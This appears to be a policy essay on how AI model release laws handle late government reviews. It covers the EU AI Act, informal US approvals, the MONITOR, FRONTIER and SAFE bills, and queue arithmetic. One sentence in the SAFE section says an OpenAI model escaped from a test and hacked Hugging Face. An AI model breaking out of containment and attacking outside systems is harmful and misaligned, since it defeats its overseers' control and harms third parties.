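A chief executive cannot replace a government reviewer, but the reviewer can be late. A law on AI models can let a company release a model unless the government blocks it, so the company can go ahead if the review is late. Or it can forbid release until the government approves, and then a late review delays the release. As of December 2026, the EU's law follows the first design, American practice resembles the second, and Congress has bills of both kinds.

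### Europe lets models out and can pull them back

The EU's AI Act lets companies sell general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, without the European Commission's approval. The developer of a very large model must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model meets, or will meet, a threshold for computing power used in training, but it doesn't have to wait for a reply before selling the model. It must also assess and reduce the model's risks.

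Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Article 92 lets it test a model, and Article 93 lets it ask a company to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw the model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

No deadline forces the Commission to clear or block a model. If it has too few staff, models stay on the market unexamined, though it can still act against them later. That power is a reasonable safeguard for a model on the company's own servers, but a weak one for a model whose weights are already public.

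A split also favours the developer. The Commission has 27 members and needs 14 votes to act, so a 13-13 split with one seat empty would leave a model on sale. But the Commission can decide in writing, by a method much like NATO's silence procedure, so members' silence could help to restrict a model. The developer could challenge a binding decision in the EU's General Court, but would have to comply in the meantime unless the court suspended the decision.

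### American approval without a published rule

No US statute requires federal approval before a company releases a model, yet companies have waited for it. In June 2026, Anthropic said the government had ordered it to suspend access to two of its most advanced models. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, called the administration's approach haphazard (ARLnow, *Beyer calls Trump administration’s approach to AI ‘haphazard’ after advanced models pulled*, 2026). OpenAI then planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that this formalised government approval of public releases.

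OpenAI described a request from the government, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill may treat a request as an order. The government's silence then blocks a release even though no law gives it that effect. The administration issued an executive order on advanced AI in June, but Conner (2026) pointed out in October, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, that it had not published the framework it was using. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it. A developer waiting for an answer cannot easily show that the answer is late when the rules are unpublished.

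Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, but its commitments are voluntary. According to Reuters, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. If a company misses that date, the Accord itself provides no legal ground for holding back its next model. An auditor's unfinished report would not stop a release either, unless the company had promised to wait for it.

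### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for testing advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ most in what has to happen before a model is released.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations, private bodies that check developers' safety, would do much of the assessment.

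The FRONTIER Act also relies on such organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the version she and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed in July. King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that, under the July version, the verifiers would judge whether a large developer's safety framework was adequate if properly followed. King likes this approach because standards can change with the technology, without a new law. It also avoids making each model wait for approval. However, a company with an approved framework could misjudge a new model and launch it without an outside check.

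The July version gave the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) describes an unusually complete appeals process. The developer could ask for a fast hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, then go to the federal district court in Washington, and then to the D.C. Circuit. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day. The emergency power would also have been the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds, which would have ruled out informal orders based on the same danger.

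The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Beyer, Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Testing before internal use matters because a model can do damage before its release, as an OpenAI model did when it escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face.

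Under SAFE, whether a late evaluation blocks a release depends on what counts as a completed test. If evaluators have to finish first, the release must wait, but if the company only has to give them access, it can go ahead unless the Secretary intervenes. The sponsors' announcement, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises due process and emergency authority over dangerous models, but gives no review period or route of appeal.

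| Question | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a release need? | Government approval | In the July version, an adequate company framework | Government tests and compliance with federal standards |
| Who decides? | The Commerce regulator | Verifiers assess; in July's version the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model | Evaluators test, and the Commerce Secretary can block |
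| What does a late answer do? | Blocks, unless the law counts silence as approval | Lets the model out, unless an emergency order stops it | Depends on whether tests must be finished |
| Can the decision tie? | Only if a board decides | Not on an emergency order, which one official issues | Not on a block, which one official decides |
| How can a developer appeal? | Through the ordinary courts, unless the law sets another route | In July's version, a fast hearing and then two courts | The announcement promises due process without details |

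A single decision-maker cannot tie, but the verifiers below it can disagree. Suppose one verifier refuses to pass a model and the developer may hire another. If each verifier independently has a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model, a developer who can try three has a 27% chance of getting it passed. A licensing law therefore needs a rule on whether one refusal is final, or at least a duty to disclose the refusal to the next verifier.

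None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, although July's FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new substantive duties on developers over catastrophic risk. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted a similar bargain in September, combining federal power to block models with limits on state law. Two days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups urged senators to keep the states' powers. If states keep them, federal silence may not be decisive, because a state could still require more than Washington does.

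Timing is another weakness of SAFE. Hashim and colleagues note that the Secretary would receive emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, a model could be released unless somebody recognised the danger in time to issue an order.

### A deadline with no stated consequence

A deadline does not by itself determine what happens when it passes. In *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986), the Supreme Court considered a law that gave the Labor Department 120 days to decide whether a local government had misspent federal money. The department missed the deadline, but the Court let it recover the money because Congress had not said that the department would lose that power if it was late.

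If courts read an AI law the same way, a missed deadline would usually leave the law's default in place. A model that needs a license would stay unreleased. If the law allows release unless the government objects, the company could go ahead, though the government might still be able to block the model later. A company that wants a missed deadline to count as approval therefore needs Congress to write that into the law.

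A developer waiting on a late reviewer would have some help from the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. The Act requires agencies to decide licence applications within a reasonable time and lets courts order action that an agency has unreasonably delayed. But a court can normally order the agency only to decide, not to approve the model. The lawsuit may also take longer than the review, and the developer would be suing an agency whose approval it will need for its next model.

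An emergency order reverses the positions, because the government has already acted and the developer needs a quick ruling to get its model back. Requiring the Secretary to justify the order, as July's FRONTIER Act did, makes a mistaken order easier to correct. That requirement could also restore a dangerous model because the evidence was still incomplete, especially if the emergency began only days earlier.

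### Paralysis by queue, approval by flood

Opponents of licensing fear that if a missed deadline blocks a model's release, an understaffed regulator would stop useful models without finding anything wrong with them. A government hostile to AI could do the same on purpose by leaving posts empty. Supporters worry that if a missed deadline allows release, a government hostile to regulation could let every model through by cutting the reviewers' budget.

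The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies a problem with a proposed framework that would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to test models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the tests ran past a deadline. The effectiveness of the requirement would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish the tests on time.

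A simple queue shows how quickly a small shortage can grow. Suppose staff can finish an average of five reviews a month, handle them in order, and complete even the late ones. If submissions arrive at random at an average rate of λ a month, and review times also vary randomly, the standard formula for the chance that a review is unfinished after t months is

e^(−(5 − λ)t), for λ below 5.

| Submissions a month | Average time to finish | Unfinished after two months | Unfinished after four months |
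|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 month | 14% | 2% |
| 4.5 | 2 months | 37% | 14% |
| 4.8 | 5 months | 67% | 45% |

If submissions rise by a fifth, from 4 to 4.8 a month, the share that miss a two-month deadline rises from one in seven to two in three. If a missed deadline counts as approval, a developer who wants less scrutiny can gain by submitting many minor versions, or by filing a difficult model when the reviewers are busiest. The deadline also gives the developer less reason to answer questions promptly.

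If a missed deadline blocks release, a company that floods the government with applications delays its own models. But it also delays its rivals, so a company with a strong model already on the market might not mind. Fees, or a limit on how many applications each company can have pending, would make this tactic less attractive under either rule. The arithmetic also assumes that applications arrive at random at a steady average rate. AI companies often respond to one another's launches, and a rush of simultaneous applications would make delays worse.

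The better default after a missed deadline depends partly on how long the wait lasts. Suppose one submitted model in a hundred is dangerous, a finished review would always catch it, and a two-month delay removes a tenth of a safe model's benefit. Waiting is then better if a dangerous release does more than about 10 times as much harm as a safe one does good. If the review never finishes and the whole benefit is lost, that threshold rises to 99 times. Long delays therefore weaken the case for licensing, which gives its supporters good reason to care about the regulator's budget.

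Private verifiers could add capacity, but the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined would require building a private verification industry from scratch. The institute suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. The government would still need to hire people who understand the models, and AI companies compete for them too.

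### Between a yes and a no

One way to soften either default is to allow a single extension, roughly as US merger law does. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies planning a large merger usually have to wait 30 days. The government can extend the wait once by asking for more information, generally until 30 days after the companies have supplied it. After that, it normally has to go to court to stop the merger. This prevents companies from submitting an incomplete file and waiting for the deadline to pass. It also prevents officials from restarting the waiting period repeatedly, as FERC's staff could with deficiency letters.

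An extension works best for a regulator that nearly keeps up with submissions. In the example, two more months cut the unfinished share from 14% to 2% when four submissions arrive a month, but only from 67% to 45% when 4.8 arrive. The law would still need a default for submissions that remain unfinished.

The government's request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 is a precedent for limited release. A small group of users can start work while the review continues, which reduces the harm from delay and may reveal problems that tests missed. But a few users can still misuse a model, and limited release does not reduce the danger from the company's internal use. The review should also have a deadline, because without one, limited release could become a permanent refusal to allow general release that nobody has to justify.

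Limited release suits a model that the company can switch off. If a review runs late, the law could let the company offer a hosted model to a small group of screened users but forbid it to publish the weights until it had explicit approval. That would partly answer the complaint about paralysis without allowing an irreversible release just because a deadline was missed.

Another body, such as a court, could also decide late or disputed cases. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, describes a proposal that would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a model that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neely welcomes a court-enforceable test but questions whether a company should write the test it will have to pass. The burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent", a word the Chemical Safety Board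 criticised in the offshore drilling rules, could matter more than the thresholds for deaths and damage.

Under Anthropic's proposal, Commerce has to decide to go to court, so referral is not automatic. If its staff have not finished testing a model, they may have too little evidence to ask for a block. ARI wants a fair and clearly defined procedure for prohibiting, restricting or pausing a model in the most serious cases. An automatic referral rule could send every unfinished review of a high-risk model to a judge or senior official, who would have a short fixed period to rule. The judge or official could also miss the deadline, so the law would have to state whether the model's release must wait for the ruling.
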